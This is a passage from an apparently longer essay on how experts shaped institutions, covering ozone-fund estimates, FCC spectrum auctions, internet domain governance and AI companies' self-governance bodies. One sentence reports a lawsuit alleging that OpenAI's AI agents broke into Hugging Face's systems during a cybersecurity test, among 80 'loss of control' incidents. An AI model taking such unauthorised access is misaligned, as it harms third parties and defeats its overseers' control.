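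In 2026 the panel's hardest task was to estimate how much money the Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. Its first estimate was $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. At a meeting in Bangkok in July, the United States complained that the panel had costed "maximalist" scenarios, while China, Indonesia and others wanted governments to pay what the panel had estimated. In response to questions from Japan, the panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that 19 more developing countries would ratify the limits on HFCs. In November allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported the panel's revised estimate of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

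Governments then agreed on $695 million, according to allAfrica, or little more than half of the lowest estimate. Of this, $335 million was carried over from earlier years, which lends some support to the donors' complaint that previous estimates had been too high. But the panel had to calculate from each country's official baseline rather than its actual consumption, under instructions that governments themselves had negotiated the year before.

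## Spectrum auctions designed by economists

Under the ozone treaty, engineers reported what was feasible and diplomats wrote the rules. When the American government began to auction radio licences in 1994, economists devised the main rules themselves. They worked rather like engineers, using mathematical models and laboratory tests. If they succeeded, at least part of institutional design can be a technical discipline, although its experts are economists rather than radio engineers.

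A radio licence lets a company transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. Companies that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments ration licences. Governments want each licence to go to the company that will use it best. But only the companies have much idea of what a licence is worth to them, and if licences are free, every applicant will claim to deserve one.

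The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, used to award licences through hearings at which lawyers argued for their clients' plans, sometimes for years. In 1982 Congress let it hold lotteries instead. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, reports that the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Many winners were speculators who had no intention of running a telephone company. Operators then had to buy the licences from them, which helped to delay nationwide mobile service, as Milgrom explains in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2004).

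### A rule that rewards honesty

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction in which bidders have no reason to hide what they would pay. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose a licence is worth $10 million to a company. The table shows the company's profit, in millions of dollars, from three possible bids.

| Company's bid | Highest rival bid: $7m | Highest rival bid: $9m | Highest rival bid: $12m |
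|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | 3 | 0 (loses the auction) | 0 (loses the auction) |
| $10m, the true value | 3 | 1 | 0 (loses the auction) |
| $13m | 3 | 1 | −2 |

If a licence is worth $10 million to a company, bidding less never reduces the price the company pays, because a rival's bid sets that price, but it can mean losing a licence worth having. Bidding more makes a difference only when the company wins the licence for more than it is worth. A bid of exactly $10 million therefore does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do. Economists call such a rule "incentive compatible", meaning that participants serve their own interests best by telling the truth.

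Under the more familiar rule, winners pay their own bids, so a company that bids the full $10 million a licence is worth to it gains nothing by winning. It has to guess how much less it can bid and still win, and if it guesses badly, the licence may go to a company that values it less.

### Licences for six dollars

On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, New Zealand adopted the second-price rule for its first spectrum sales, in 1990. It set no minimum price. Milgrom quotes an extreme case from McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), in which a firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the second-highest bid of NZ$6. Another firm bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

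The licences may still have gone to the right firms despite these prices. If only one firm wants a licence, it should probably have it, and it can use the licence just as well after paying NZ$6. But anyone could see how much more the winners had been willing to pay, which embarrassed the government. McAfee concludes in *Auction Design for the Real World* that a seller who expects little competition should set a minimum price. With a minimum of NZ$1 million, the firm that bid NZ$7 million would have paid that amount. But the firm that bid NZ$100,000 would have gone without a licence, and the licence might have stayed unused.

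New Zealand also made a mistake that probably did send licences to the wrong firms. It sold seven nearly identical television licences at the same time, but in separate auctions. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting organisation, bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one. The seventh licence went to a firm that had bid about NZ$255,000. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding applies to a single licence whose value doesn't depend on winning others. A firm that wants one of seven similar licences has to guess which will attract the fewest rivals.

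The New Zealand government responded by making winners pay their own bids. This hid bidders' profits from the public, but they had to guess what their rivals would bid. *About spectrum auctions*, a history by the regulator, Radio Spectrum Management, records that New Zealand later used simultaneous ascending auctions. American economists had by then worked out how to run them.

### The American design

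The economist Ronald Coase proposed selling spectrum in 1959, but Congress did not agree to auctions until 1993, when they solved a problem for politicians. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* quotes a New York Times account in which the Reagan administration pushed the idea, Democrats in Congress resisted it, and the Clinton administration won them over because it wanted the revenue. A speaker in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) also stresses the need for money and the failure of the lotteries.

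Congress gave the FCC about a year to begin spectrum auctions. Evan Kwerel, an economist on its staff, led the design work, and the FCC hired John McMillan to advise it. Telephone companies knew little about auctions either, so they hired their own economists. Pacific Bell hired Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, both of Stanford, and AirTouch hired Preston McAfee. Kwerel based his recommendation largely on what these three proposed.

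In the simultaneous ascending auction that economists designed, the FCC offers all the licences at once and takes bids in rounds. After each round it publishes the highest bid on every licence. A new bid must exceed that figure by a set amount, such as 5 or 10 per cent, and every licence stays open until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. If two similar licences cover San Francisco and the price of one reaches $60 million while the other is at $50 million, a company can switch to the cheaper one, so it doesn't have to guess in advance which will attract less competition.

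This creates a new problem, because every company would prefer to watch the others bid before revealing its own plans, and if they all wait, nobody bids. Milgrom and Wilson therefore added an "activity rule". A company is active on a licence if it holds the highest bid or makes a new one. In the first auctions, companies had to be active on a third of the licences they hoped to win, then on two-thirds, and finally on all of them. A company hoping for 12 licences would start by bidding on at least four. If it was still active on only four when the requirement rose to two-thirds, it could no longer win more than six.

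Radio engineering still affected what the FCC sold, because economists could not work out how to divide the spectrum from auction theory alone. A two-way pager is a weak transmitter and needs a quiet frequency for its replies, while a powerful central transmitter can use a noisy one. The FCC sold the two frequencies as a pair so that no company could win only one of the two it needed.

Auctions are harder to design when licences are worth more together for commercial reasons. Suppose a company values each of two licences at $1 million alone but the pair at $3 million. If it bids up to $1.5 million for each, it may win only one and lose $500,000. Some economists wanted to let companies bid for packages of licences. But ten licences can form 1,023 packages, and small bidders may fail to combine against a large one. If a national company offers $100 million for two regions, two local companies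 that value their regions at $60 million each could outbid it together, but each would prefer the other to bid more. The FCC decided against package bidding in 1994.

### Testing rules in a laboratory

Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, describes how experiments helped with questions that theory could not answer. The Caltech economist Charles Plott wrote about the role of experiments in the FCC's consultations. In a later study for the FCC, the firm Cybernomics compared the simultaneous ascending auction with one that allowed package bids, varying how much more the items were worth together than apart. As this extra value grew, the ascending auction allocated the items less efficiently, while the package auction did about as well as before but took many more rounds.

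This was evidence that package bidding could work, at least in a simple setting. It did not show how often American telephone companies would need package bidding, since nobody knew how much more the real licences were worth together than separately. Bidders and their advisers continued to argue about the results.

Roth and two colleagues ran a cleaner test of a single rule, the one that determines when an auction ends. On eBay, auctions ended at a fixed time, and many people bid in the last seconds. Amazon's auctions stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid, and buyers there bid earlier. The two sites also differed in other ways. Because an auction, unlike a regulatory agency, can be rerun in an afternoon, the researchers could sell the same goods under both rules and assign bidders to them at random. The fixed deadline again produced late bidding.

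### Revenue and defaults

The first auction began in July 1994 and sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. Five were of the same type, and each sold for exactly $80 million. According to McAfee, companies then bid over $15 billion for licences for a new generation of mobile telephones, though this figure probably includes bids that the winners never paid in full. *Auctioning the Airwaves* cites earlier estimates of what auctions could raise, ranging from $1.3 billion to $12.6 billion. By about 2008, governments in dozens of countries had used the design to sell more than $100 billion of spectrum.

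The equal prices are better evidence for the design than the revenue is. McAfee and colleagues, who are judging their own work, admit that high revenue does not prove that licences went to the best users, since a monopolist can also raise revenue by restricting supply. The auction also could not protect companies from bad forecasts. One of the $80 million paging licences was resold for $20 million in 1999, then for under $4 million after its new owner went bankrupt.

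The FCC's worst failure came from its attempt to help small firms. Congress had told it to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses and those owned by women and members of minority groups. In a later auction of mobile-telephone licences, the C block auction, the FCC let small firms pay by instalments on generous terms. Roth quotes the economist Peter Cramton as saying that this "led to all the major bidders defaulting and declaring bankruptcy". The spectrum could then stand idle while courts or Congress settled who owned the licences. The FCC stopped offering instalments in 1997.

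Letting bidders pay in instalments can distort an auction. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $100 million. A company that will pay in full in either case should offer no more than the average, $60 million. A second company, with few other assets, puts down $5 million and owes the rest. If the licence is worth only $20 million, it can default and lose just its deposit. At a price of $90 million, it therefore has an equal chance of gaining $10 million or losing $5 million, so it will outbid the first company even if it is no better at running a telephone service.

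The FCC had guarded against a similar trick during the auction. In an Australian sale of satellite-television licences, a bidder submitted a series of bids and then withdrew the highest ones, which cut the price of one licence from A$212 million to A$117 million. The FCC therefore required deposits and made companies that withdrew a bid pay for any resulting fall in the final price. The instalment plan gave companies another way to abandon their bids at little cost, after the auction had ended. A banker or a bankruptcy lawyer might well have noticed this before an auction theorist did.

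### The economist as engineer

Roth compares economic theory to the physics of a suspension bridge. A simple model with gravity and rigid beams explains why the bridge stands up, but its builders also have to know about wind, soil and metal. Market designers likewise need theory to see how people will respond to a rule, experiments and computer simulations when they can't work out the answer from theory, and close attention to detail. Details mattered in the FCC's auctions, for example, because some bidders began using the final digits of their bids to signal which licences they wanted or to threaten rivals. In 1997 the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts.

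Roth's main example is the system that matches about 20,000 American doctors a year with hospital training posts. When its board asked him to redesign it in 1995, he found that none of the theorems in his own book applied directly, because married couples wanted two jobs in the same city. In theory, couples could make it impossible to find a stable matching, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Roth could not tell from the theory how often this would happen, so he ran the new procedure on past years' data and found that such problems were rare.

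Roth also expected computer programmers to design many online markets, because they had some of the essential skills. He compared them to the barbers who once performed surgery in England because they had sharp blades and could stop bleeding. Surgery improved after surgeons learned medicine. Roth hoped market designers would build a similar literature by reporting what they had tried and what had happened.

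The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer (2002) doubts that the advanced theory matters so much. He calls good auction design "mostly good elementary economics" and thinks the main tasks are to prevent collusion and attract new competitors. Britain's sale of mobile licences in 2000, which he helped to design, supports his view. The government first planned to sell four licences, and four companies already operated in the market, so newcomers had little reason to bid. He and his colleagues considered an elaborate two-stage auction to attract them. The government then found room for a fifth licence, used an ordinary ascending auction and raised about $34 billion.

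### Why this case was unusually favourable

Much of the hardest work was done before the economists started. Congress had decided to sell licences and had set goals that included "efficient and intensive use" of the spectrum. People disagreed about what "efficient" meant until officials settled on a definition that Vice President Al Gore summed up as giving licences to "those who value them the most". This left the economists with something close to a well-defined problem. They did not have to decide whether a rural telephone service should have a frequency that it needed but could not afford, although they still faced part of that question because Congress wanted to help small businesses.

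The economists could also measure success quickly, by checking whether similar licences sold for similar prices and whether companies had assembled the regions they wanted. This test was imperfect because a company may pay more for a licence when it hopes to shut out competitors, and its bid looks the same as one from a company with a better service. The FCC dealt with this by limiting how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, an ordinary competition policy that doesn't require auction theory.

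Enforcement was also easier for the FCC than for the atomic board of 1946. The FCC already decided who could transmit, and companies came to the auction because they wanted licenses it controlled, whereas the board had to design an authority that the Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. The FCC also had no older auction method that its staff might have defended.

Companies still tried to influence the rules. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, lobbied for a single nationwide licence because the FCC would have barred its main rivals from bidding for one. McAfee and colleagues, who had themselves been paid by the bidders and the FCC, write that academic economists generally refused to defend their clients' interests against the public's. Roth left it to "a more careful historian" to check whether economists' views on package bidding had matched their clients' interests.

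Economists controlled only part of the design of California's electricity market. Wholesale prices could rise freely, but regulators capped what utilities could charge households. When wholesale prices rose far above that cap, the utilities had to sell power for much less than they paid for it and came close to bankruptcy.

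## Internet engineers and the control of domain names

The economists who designed the spectrum auctions worked with a regulator that had the legal power to issue licences. The engineers who built the internet had no such power, and for years they managed without it. They wrote technical standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that first met in 1986 and still sets the standards for e-mail and for moving data between networks. When they tried in the 1990s to decide who could sell domain names such as example.com, their usual methods failed, and the American government pushed them into a different kind of body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

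### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join the mailing lists where its working groups make their final decisions. In 1992 many participants were angry because a small board had tried to choose the basis for the next version of the internet's main protocol. At a meeting that July, the computer scientist David Clark summed up their beliefs: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code is a working program, which the engineers value more than a design on paper. They also changed how they choose their leaders, who are now picked by a committee drawn by lot from volunteers who regularly attend meetings, so a company cannot know in advance whom to lobby.

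Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group has rough consensus when it has answered every serious objection, however many people hold it. Suppose 100 engineers support a new protocol and five warn that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody answers their objection, the group does not have rough consensus. In another case, five experts settle on a familiar algorithm, while a sixth prefers one that runs especially well on his own hardware. The others reply that the familiar one works well enough there too and is less risky. He then gets a hundred colleagues to e-mail the list in his support. The chair asks each of them for new information, but none has any, so the chair may declare rough consensus despite their objections.

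At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal instead of raising their hands. Nobody can count hums, so the result is harder to mistake for a vote, and the chair uses it only to decide where to start the discussion. This gives chairs a lot of power, though objectors can appeal. Resnick also complained that many groups had drifted into something close to voting, so his account fits the ideal better than what groups actually did.

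The method suits technical standards partly because engineers can test many of the objections, for example by running a protocol on a busy network to see whether it clogs. Anyone who dislikes a standard can also ignore it, because the IETF cannot make companies adopt it. The drawback is that adoption is slow when everybody has to move together. In 1995 the IETF published IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses than the old system, and thirty years later only about half of Google's users could connect with it.

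Resnick warns chairs against "horse-trading", in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal and the group adopts both. This leaves two known flaws in the protocol. But people usually settle disputes over money or territory by making such trades. Under the ozone treaty, for example, richer countries paid for poorer countries' cooperation. A group that rules out such deals will find it hard to divide anything up.

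### One list for the whole world

The domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. To find www.example.org, a computer first queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .org. One of those directs it to example.org's own server, which returns the address. The root servers all hold copies of one short file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .com or .fr. Whoever controls that file decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them.

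People who dislike the official root zone can set up rival root servers, and several did in the 1990s. But most internet users cannot reach a name that exists only in a rival root. In February 1997 Paul Vixie, who maintained the most widely used name-server software, warned in *Just got on this thing (perhaps very belatedly)*, a mailing-list exchange, that one such root held data "only a small fraction of the net sees" and that its entries would conflict with everybody else's.

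Domain names are scarce too. Trademark law lets an airline and a maker of taps share the name Delta, because customers will not confuse them, but there is only one delta.com. In 1994 a journalist registered mcdonalds.com before the hamburger chain did, and gave it up after the company paid for a school's internet equipment.

For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was in charge of the root. He had kept lists of the internet's numbers since the early 1970s, and people came to call his small operation the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The Defense Department paid for it, but his authority rested mostly on trust. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, said many people considered Postel the internet's gold standard, according to an obituary in the Dutch magazine Computable (1998).

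Postel showed good political instincts when he gave countries the two-letter codes on an existing international list, because he never had to decide what counted as a country. But he set out his principles in 1994, when there was little money in domain names. He wrote that people should think about domains in terms of service to the community instead of rights and ownership. According to Domain Mondo (2015), a blog about domain names, he also thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create more top-level domains. In 1995 Network Solutions, which ran .com under an agreement with the government, began charging $50 a year for each name.

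### The committee's plan

In 1996 Postel proposed up to 150 new top-level domains, so that other companies could compete with Network Solutions. Trademark owners were among those who objected. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that engineers had founded in 1992, then organised an eleven-member International Ad Hoc Committee to write a better plan. The committee included network engineers, trademark lawyers and officials from the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property.

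In February 1997 the committee proposed seven new domains, including .firm, .web and .info. A single nonprofit registry would keep the records, and competing companies, called registrars, would sell names to the public. Panels under the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) would hear trademark complaints. Separating the registry from the sellers was good institutional design, and competing registrars began selling .com names two years later.

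The plan was weak because nobody had clearly given the committee the right to carry it out. Supporters signed an agreement in Geneva in May 1997, and dozens of companies paid to become registrars. But Network Solutions wanted to keep its business, and the operators of rival roots wanted their own domains in the official root. The American government, which had contracts with both Postel and Network Solutions, had not agreed to the plan either.

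At the end of January 1998 the government published its own proposal, the Green Paper, which favoured several competing registries over one shared registry. Postel said in February, in the Los Angeles Times article *Net’s Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, that the only workable plan was one "that essentially everyone agrees to". The IETF made decisions in roughly this way. But Network Solutions objected because it stood to lose money, and the engineers could not resolve that objection by designing a better protocol.

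### The redirected root servers

Network Solutions ran the server that held the master copy of the root zone, and the other twelve root servers copied from it. On 28 January 1998, two days before the Green Paper came out, Postel e-mailed the operators of eight of these twelve servers to ask that they copy from a machine at his own institute instead, and they did, according to Domain Mondo. Computable reported six operators, and the news site Tech Monitor reported five servers. Users noticed nothing, because Postel's machine passed on the same data as Network Solutions. But he could now have added the committee's seven domains to the file that these servers published.

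Postel reversed the change after a telephone conversation with Magaziner and described it as a test. He told Tech Monitor that the test had ended on 4 February and had shown that the root servers could manage such a transition.

Observers were still arguing about Postel's motives years later. Dave Crocker, who had served on the ad hoc committee, maintained that the redirection was a technical test. A contributor to *DNS root redirection test*, an e-mail discussion, explained that Network Solutions might have broken away with the master copy, so Postel needed to check that others could carry on without the company. Craig Simon, who wrote a dissertation on the episode, disagreed in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* (2002). He thought Postel was trying to put the root under IANA's control. Another message in that discussion points out that Postel's original e-mail announced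 a "small step" in a change of management and did not mention a test. It also cites a taped interview in which Magaziner said that Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face.

The original e-mail is the best evidence of what Postel intended, and it supports Simon's view. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer concludes that the American government was stronger than the "mythical" internet community. The episode also gave companies a reason to distrust the old arrangement, because one respected man could redirect most of the root servers with an e-mail.

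### ICANN and its voters

In June 1998 the government published a revised policy calling for a private nonprofit corporation to take over. Postel and a lawyer, Joe Sims, drafted the bylaws of the new corporation, ICANN, which was founded in California on 30 September. Postel was to be its chief technology officer, according to Wired, but he died on 16 October.

ICANN dealt quickly with trademarks, using a procedure that lawyers had devised. Under a policy it adopted in 1999, trademark owners can take over a .com name if they prove three things: the name is confusingly similar to the mark, its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Arbitrators usually decide from written arguments. Lawyers have long experience of judging bad faith, which engineers cannot test for.

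Deciding whom ICANN should represent was much harder. It could answer to the companies that sold names, the people who owned them, governments, or everybody who used the internet. Its original bylaws reserved about half the board for directors elected by ordinary users. In 2000 ICANN held a worldwide vote for five of these seats, one for each region. About 158,000 people registered, and about 34,000 voted. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN, who later sued it for access to its records and won. Europeans chose Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

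The voters were a tiny share of the world's internet users. In Africa only a few hundred people had qualified to vote, while campaigns in countries such as Germany and Japan had urged people to register. An IETF chair can ignore a hundred newcomers who have nothing to add, but an election official has to count their votes. In 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called global elections unworkable, and the board abolished them. Lynn's worry was reasonable because nobody could say who belonged to the electorate, which is also the reason Resnick gives for the IETF's refusal to vote. The directors also had some reason to dislike elections that brought critics onto the board.

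A nominating committee now chooses eight of ICANN's sixteen voting directors. Organisations concerned with names and addresses choose six, groups representing users choose one, and the president holds the remaining seat. Engineers helped to found ICANN, but the IETF now has only an advisory role, through a non-voting liaison like the one governments have.

### The end of American oversight

After 1998 the Commerce Department still had to approve every change to the root zone. It rarely interfered, but other governments resented this power, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department offered to give up the role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place.

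People involved in ICANN then spent two years designing a replacement. Their main difficulty was that the department's contract had also been an outside check on ICANN, because the department could in principle give the work to someone else. They created an "Empowered Community" of five groups, including governments and users, which can together reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its directors. They also let an independent review panel make binding decisions. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

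The IETF has a simpler safeguard because it can end the agreement under which ICANN keeps registers of the technical numbers that IETF standards use. If ICANN does this badly, the engineers can move the work elsewhere. Owners of .com names lack this option because they cannot move their names to a different root.

### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell .org, which it had run through a subsidiary since 2003. Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, offered $1.135 billion. The society would have gained a permanent endowment for its work, which includes supporting the IETF. But charities with .org names feared higher prices, because ICANN had removed the limit on price increases a few months earlier. The deal would also have left the registry with $360 million of debt. Ethos promised to limit price rises for several years, but this did not satisfy its critics.

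The registry's contract allowed ICANN to refuse a change of control. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who oversees nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale, and its board did so on 30 April. The mechanisms that ICANN's participants had created in 2016 therefore played little part, and an American official still had influence because Postel and Sims had founded ICANN in California. Postel had advised people not to think of domains as property, but 25 years later the engineers' own society treated .org as something it could sell.

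### The applications of 2026

In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains. It received nearly 2,000 and eventually approved more than 1,200, according to CircleID's *ICANN Opens New gTLD Applications for First Time Since 2012* (2026). The next round opened on 30 April 2026, with a basic fee of $227,000 per application. By 17 November, 1,610 applications were going ahead. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports that 709 of them were competing with at least one other. For example, OpenAI and six other applicants wanted .agi, according to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026).

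Economists and lawyers supplied most of the methods for settling these contests. If competing applicants cannot settle in one of the few permitted ways, ICANN auctions the name and keeps the proceeds, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. In the 2012 round, applicants could hold private auctions in which the losers shared the winner's payment. A speculator could therefore profit by applying for a name and losing, a problem an auction theorist would probably have foreseen. ICANN has now banned private auctions, according to National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026).

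Trademark owners can object to an application through WIPO. According to Law-Now's *Joining The Dots* (2026), WIPO panels ask whether use of the proposed name would take unfair advantage of a trademark, damage its distinctiveness or reputation, or confuse people. Others can object that a name offends accepted legal norms of morality, is too similar to another name, or faces substantial opposition from the community it refers to.

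Engineers still handle the questions they can test. Many private networks use made-up endings such as .home, and queries for these sometimes leak to the root servers. If ICANN created a real .home, some of those queries would start reaching a stranger's computer. ICANN's *2026 Round News* lists a February request for a contractor to help with temporary delegation, in which ICANN adds a name to the root for a while so that engineers can measure collisions between private and public names.

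Measurements of this kind cannot determine who should get the names. TechRadar reports that applicants from North America and Europe submitted about 85 per cent of the applications. CaptainDNS counts only 50 that came through ICANN's programme for applicants who need financial help. The spectrum auctions also favoured bidders with money, but Congress had chosen to hold them and had set their goals, whereas no legislature has decided that .agi should go to the highest bidder.

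### The United Nations review

Many governments want more control over the internet. A UN summit in 2005 left ICANN in charge of the domain name system and led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where people discuss policy but cannot make binding rules. In 2025 the General Assembly reviewed these arrangements. Russia and some developing countries wanted a separate track in which governments could negotiate recommendations, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*. Supporters of the forum feared that governments would then run it.

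The negotiations nearly collapsed in December. The United States indicated it might call for a vote on the text, partly because it objected to references to gender and climate. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the forum, and the government let the text pass. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the forum permanent and asked it to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", a phrase that both sides could accept.

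The governments agreed that companies, engineers and campaigners should continue to take part in internet governance. The Internet Society called the result "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. But CircleID reports that the governments kept all these groups out of the room while negotiating the final wording.

### Would governments have split the internet?

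Critics can argue that the engineers' methods failed as soon as somebody had to lose. The engineers could not win over Network Solutions, Postel backed down after one telephone call, and the rules that now settle most disputes came from lawyers and economists. But lawyers and international officials had also helped write the failed 1997 plan, and the troubles over elections and accountability came after the American government had set the terms for ICANN. No profession had a ready answer to who should choose the board of a worldwide naming system.

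Defenders reply that the engineers and ICANN kept a single root working, while governments would have split it. Their best evidence is ICANN's response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On 28 February Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused two days later, saying it had to remain neutral and keep the internet working. If it had agreed, Russia and other countries would have had a strong reason to set up their own roots. Postel had avoided similar trouble by declining to judge which places were countries.

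However, governments do not always split the systems they share. They have agreed on telephone country codes for decades through the UN's telecommunications agency, and a caller in Paris can still reach Moscow. Country codes were probably easier to agree on than domain names, because companies do not claim them as trademarks.

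## Governance bodies built inside AI companies

Until 2016 the American government acted as an outside check on ICANN. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, had no such check when they designed bodies to restrain themselves. They made self-binding commitments, which means they tried to limit what they could do later, when money or competition might tempt them. Such a commitment involves a technical decision about what to measure and an institutional decision about who can enforce it when the company no longer wants to comply.

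### OpenAI's board and its staff

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' profits. The non-profit's board controlled this company and had a duty to make sure that highly capable AI benefited humanity. Investors had no vote, and a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

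On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, had almost no warning. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

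The directors had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work itself if it had hired OpenAI's staff. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in control of a company with few employees.

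They also handled the dismissal badly. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it about the release of ChatGPT in advance. Employees might have been less united if they had heard this at the time. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

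Technical knowledge had little to do with this. The directors were judging whether they could trust the chief executive rather than interpreting a test result, and Sutskever's understanding of neural networks did not help him predict how 700 colleagues would react.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a social purpose against profit, and to end the non-profit's control of it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI decided to keep the non-profit in control. The restructuring took effect that October and removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

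The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, though most of the same people sit on both boards. A safety committee of the foundation can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own tests. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. When directors decide safety questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general made these terms a condition of allowing the restructuring, so officials outside OpenAI now have an interest in enforcing them.

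The committee could still face a revolt like the one the board faced in 2023, since staff and investors would lose money if it stopped a profitable release. But delaying one model is less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and the committee can point to test results that OpenAI's engineers can check themselves.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best-known incident behind the lawsuit, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a state official can take them to court whether or not OpenAI's directors agree.

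### Anthropic's thresholds

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders had not taken the company's founding promises seriously. This is a rival's account, but it explains why Anthropic put its own promises in writing.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of its kind. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels biologists use. Each level combined a capability threshold with the safeguards a model would need once it crossed that threshold. If Anthropic's models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, the company would delay their release or pause training. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls this approach elegant.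 Much of the debate about AI policy depends on how soon people expect dangerous capabilities, but people who disagree about that can still agree on what to do if a test finds them.

Under one threshold, a model would need the third level of safeguards if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule this out for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The policy therefore made the company release the model with stronger protection against theft and filters to block dangerous answers, even though no one had yet proved that these costly precautions were necessary.

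The case also showed how hard the measurement was. Testers can establish that a model answers questions about viruses as well as a specialist does, but finding out whether a novice could use it to produce a weapon is much harder, because much of the difficulty of producing one lies in laboratory work. Even when a threshold looks precise on paper, a company may therefore be able to interpret its test results as falling on either side of it.

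Anthropic's own executives had to interpret ambiguous results. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided which safeguards a model needed. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, had trained as physicists. The board could amend the policy after consulting the company's trustees. Staff could report violations internally, but no outsider could force Anthropic to pause or prevent it from changing the rule that required a pause.

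### Version 3.0 and the case for revising promises

Anthropic changed that rule in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to publish a roadmap of planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. But the company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. It would consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

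Anthropic's first defence is that early rules are bound to contain mistakes. Its staff wrote the 2023 thresholds before they knew how to test for many of the capabilities. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the highest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined foreign government. If Anthropic could never revise such rules, it would have to either obey bad ones or write vague ones from the start.

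This is a good argument for changing thresholds, but a weaker one for letting the company change them alone. Governments also planned to revise the limits in the ozone treaty, but a chemical company could not loosen them when they became inconvenient. Anthropic could have stayed free to improve its tests while requiring its trustees' consent to weaken the promise to pause.

The second defence is about competition. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival with weaker safeguards and needs six months to make its next model safe. If it pauses for six months, the rival catches up after two and leads for the next four. The dangerous capability arrives only two months later than it would have, and from a less careful company. If Anthropic were eight months ahead, it could pause for six and still be in front.

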